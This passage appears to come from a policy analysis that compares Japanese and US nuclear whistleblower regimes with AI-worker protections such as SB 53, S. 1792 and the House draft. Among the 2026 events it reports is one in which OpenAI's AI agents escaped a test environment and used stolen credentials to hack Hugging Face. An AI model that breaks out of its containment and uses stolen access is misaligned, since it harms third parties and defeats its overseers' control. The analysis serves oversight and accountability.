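NISA rewrote its procedures in October 2002. It brought in a committee of outside experts to supervise cases, set a target of about six months for each investigation and began publishing the results. Tanabe reported that by 1 February 2006 NISA had closed 30 cases and had one open. It found violations or safety problems in almost none of them, though a few led to improvements. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, for example, NISA told TEPCO to tighten its rules on removing objects from radiation-controlled areas.

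Those results may mean the plants were in good order or the concerns were mistaken. But NISA had not used its power to enter and inspect a plant in any of these cases. It had relied mostly on voluntary answers and on reports it required from the companies, and TEPCO's answers to Sugaoka's complaint show how much a regulator can miss that way.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA in 2012, has stricter rules on protecting workers' identities. Its *原子力施設安全情報申告制度運用要領等の改正について* (2018) requires officials to explain the risks and get written consent before they reveal anything that could identify a worker. Staff who leak such information face discipline. The authority also accepts complaints from workers who say an operator or manufacturer has punished them for making a report.

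### Compared with the United States

Japanese officials deliberately gave TEPCO papers with Sugaoka's name on them, a failure that Japan's current rule on consent directly addresses. American regulators have also exposed whistleblowers, but the NRC described its disclosures in the 1990s as accidental.

It is less clear that the regulators differed in their willingness to act. The Japanese ministry contacted TEPCO within a day, then spent more than a year asking the company about its own conduct. The outside committee said officials should have spoken to Sugaoka directly and used their legal powers much sooner. The NRC was also slow to act on the fuel practice at Millstone, but it had far more people to check what workers told it. Its technical staff spent 56,749 hours on allegations in fiscal year 2000, roughly the work of 28 full-time employees, compared with Japan's four officials.

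## Proposals to protect employees of AI companies, compared with the nuclear law

Like the NRC's ban on gag clauses, the campaign to protect AI workers began with a dispute over a contract. In 2024 OpenAI asked a departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, to promise never to disparage the company. He refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) wrote in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage and that the law gave him little help. All three work on AI policy, and Koch runs a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

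In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". LawAI, a legal research group, thinks the dispute over OpenAI's contracts helped persuade lawmakers that a new law was needed. Senator Charles Grassley's office says he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the contracts that year. Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025.

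### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

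The researchers linked the firings to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

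The public evidence does not show which account is right. Both could be partly true, because workers who report a danger usually have to share information, and their employer may object to how they share it. The three also feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, which the NRC would call a chilling effect.

### California's law and the federal proposals

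California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its whistleblower section covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act or a danger that could lead to a catastrophe, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

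Other AI workers in California still have some protection. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) pointed out that the state's Labor Code already covers employees who report a violation of any law to the government or within the company. A programmer outside the safety teams could therefore report that the company had broken its published framework, but would have much weaker protection when reporting a danger that involved no broken rule.

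The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), known as S. 1792, would fill that gap across the country. It would protect people who report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a security lapse that could let somebody steal an advanced AI system; or
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

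Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the bill, and 22 groups later wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no hearings or other activity. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

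In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route, offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defense bill that Congress passes almost every year. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June shows an amendment from the two senators that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that the Senate had not yet debated it but could take it up later. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described both texts as proposals.

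A third federal text, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), is at an earlier stage. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June to collect comments before introducing a bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the draft's whistleblower section resembles S. 1792 in several ways, such as protecting reports made inside and outside the company.

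The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Trahan's office said in a document that whistleblower standards belonged at the federal level and that state attorneys general could enforce them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Workers in California might therefore lose their state protections and gain federal ones. By August, Suhas Subramanyam, another of the draft's sponsors, was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, with new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

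In the European Union, the AI Act extends a 2019 directive on whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees. Once a worker shows that they were harmed after making a report, the employer must prove that it had proper grounds for its action. But the directive protects reports of legal breaches, so it leaves part of the gap that the "right to warn" letter described.

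### How the texts compare with Section 211

| | Section 211 | SB 53 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of NRC licensees, their contractors and certain Department of Energy contractors | Employees of advanced AI developers who work on critical safety risks | Current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any employer |
| Danger or only a violation? | Mainly violations, though OSHA also accepts a reasonable belief in a danger | Violations of SB 53, and dangers from a catastrophic risk | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to a serious danger |
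| Who may receive the report | The employer, the NRC and Congress, and sometimes co-workers or the press | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors and others at the employer who can act |
| Burden of proof | The worker shows a contributing factor, then the employer needs clear and convincing evidence | The same | The same |
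| Forum | Department of Labor, or federal court after a year | State court | Department of Labor, or federal court with a jury after 180 days |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages and legal costs | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensatory damages and legal fees |
| Gag clauses and forced arbitration | NRC rules ban gag clauses, but the statute does not mention arbitration | Bans contracts that prevent protected reports | No contract can waive the worker's rights or require arbitration first |

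S. 1792 is more generous than Section 211 in several respects, but its deadline for complaints appears to be shorter. The bill takes its Labor Department procedure from a law that gives airline workers 90 days to complain, while nuclear workers have 180. The bill would allow up to six years to file in federal court, but only for workers who have already complained to the department, so the longer limit would not help someone who missed the department's deadline.

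Few people have compared the AI proposals with the nuclear law. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, an article by the Princeton researcher Luskin, names the 1978 law as a precedent for S. 1792. The bill itself cites the aviation law, and its list of people who may receive reports closely follows the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The comparisons in the table, and most of those that follow, are analysis rather than arguments made by the sponsors.

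Who receives a report would matter in a case like Korbak's, because neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 names outside evaluators such as METR as recipients. S. 1792 protects reports to people who work for the employer and have authority to investigate. A lawyer might argue that METR's investigators were "working for" OpenAI, but METR's independence makes that argument harder. The bill also does not name the press or the public, so it would not clearly have protected the kind of public warning Kokotajlo wanted to be free to make.

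### What officials could check a report against

An NRC inspector who receives a worker's report can check the plant against its licence, and the NRC can order repairs or a shutdown. The AI industry has only partial substitutes for this system.

No federal law requires a company to hold a licence to train or release an AI model. A June 2026 executive order set up federal reviews of new models, but they are voluntary. An AI company can usually change its practice without anyone's permission, whereas George Galatis had leverage at Millstone partly because his employer needed the NRC's permission to change its fuel practice.

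**Written requirements.** SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, which gives employees a specific requirement to cite when they report a problem. The House draft would do the same nationally, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. But the companies choose the risk thresholds. Under the draft, a company could also change its framework and wait up to 30 days before publishing the new version with its reasons. A nuclear company writes much of its own safety analysis too, but the NRC reviews that analysis before it licenses the plant.

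No AI developer has an equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors. The House draft would create a weaker version by having a federal centre license outside auditors to check whether developers followed their frameworks. The centre could refer problems to the Attorney General.

The draft also bars governments from using certain information to regulate the companies that gave it to the centre. This limit does not seem to cover a worker's own report, but it could cover the company records that officials would need to confirm that report.

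Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had warned a federal agency, before the agents broke out, that the barriers around the test were too weak and that managers had ignored the problem. If S. 1792 had been law, it would probably have protected the employee's job. But no federal standard sets how strong such barriers must be, and the agency might have had no right to enter the company or stop the test. It could have asked questions, and OpenAI could have answered that it considered the barriers adequate.

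The report might still have done some good. Managers might have fixed the barriers once they knew the government was asking, and a congressional committee could have demanded documents. If the company had broken an existing law, prosecutors could have acted. The General Electric engineers had roughly the same options when they took their concerns to Congress in 1976, but in their case the NRC already existed and had to answer them.

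An AI worker's warning may be easier to check than a welder's warning about a weld now covered by concrete. If the company still has the model and its test records, an outside expert can often repeat the test. But the company controls both, so the expert needs its permission or a legal order.

### Arguments over the federal bill

Supporters argue mainly that AI companies know far more about their products than anyone else. Senator Coons said he had long worried about how much more the companies knew than regulators and researchers (Senator Coons's office, 2025). This argument is stronger for AI than for nuclear power because the government has no inspectors on site at AI companies, so it depends even more on what employees choose to tell it.

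OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* acknowledged that companies have a legitimate interest in trade secrets. S. 1792 partly protects that interest because it does not cover disclosures to journalists or competitors. But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and a company could argue that revealing its secrets was unlawful. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials in confidence when they report a suspected violation of law. It does not mention dangers that are legal, which are the main reason for the new bill. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to reports of those dangers.

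A worker's description of how an AI system escaped its controls, or how somebody could steal it, might also help an attacker. The NRC faced a similar difficulty with the flood study for plants below dams. S. 1792 lets workers report to any member of Congress but does not set up a secure way to send technical details.

Some of the bill's supporters think its wording is too vague. AIWI, the group that Koch runs, objected in its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) that the bill does not define a failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger. Sayidali and colleagues defend the other half of the test, noting that federal employees have worked under the "substantial and specific" standard for decades. However, that standard can be demanding. NRC engineers who dispute a calculation may struggle to meet it, and so could an AI researcher who criticises a company's choice of safety test.

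S. 1792 is so broad that it could also bring in many complaints that have little to do with advanced AI. For example, it would cover a bank clerk who reports that the bank's lending software breaks federal discrimination law. OSHA would investigate these complaints with fewer whistleblower staff than it had in 2023. Some would be meritless, as nuclear employers say of the complaints against them. OSHA has found merit in only about 2 percent of nuclear complaints, under the same burdens of proof, which suggests that many AI workers would also lose or settle.

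Other critics want the bill to go further. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warned that it could leave out evaluators contracted to test companies' models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI laws. They also proposed presuming retaliation in some cases, as Japan's new law does for a year after a report. Sayidali and colleagues would also cover unpaid testers, who can lose access to a model if they find something embarrassing.

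They also want the law to punish companies for imposing gag clauses. S. 1792 would make such a clause unenforceable against a protected report, but a worker who didn't know that might still obey it. The NRC can penalise a nuclear employer for the clause itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar rule for finance and used it to impose an $18 million penalty in fiscal year 2024.

Like Section 211, the bill does not offer rewards. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explained that Congress usually provides rewards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

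A bigger difference between AI and nuclear workers is that many AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which employees can sell only when the company arranges a sale. S. 1792 does not specify whether taking away those shares, or excluding someone from a sale, counts as retaliation. Suppose a company fires a researcher who finds an equally well-paid job the next week but loses $2 million in shares. Doubling the back pay would add almost nothing because the researcher lost almost no wages, so the case would depend on whether a court counted the lost shares.
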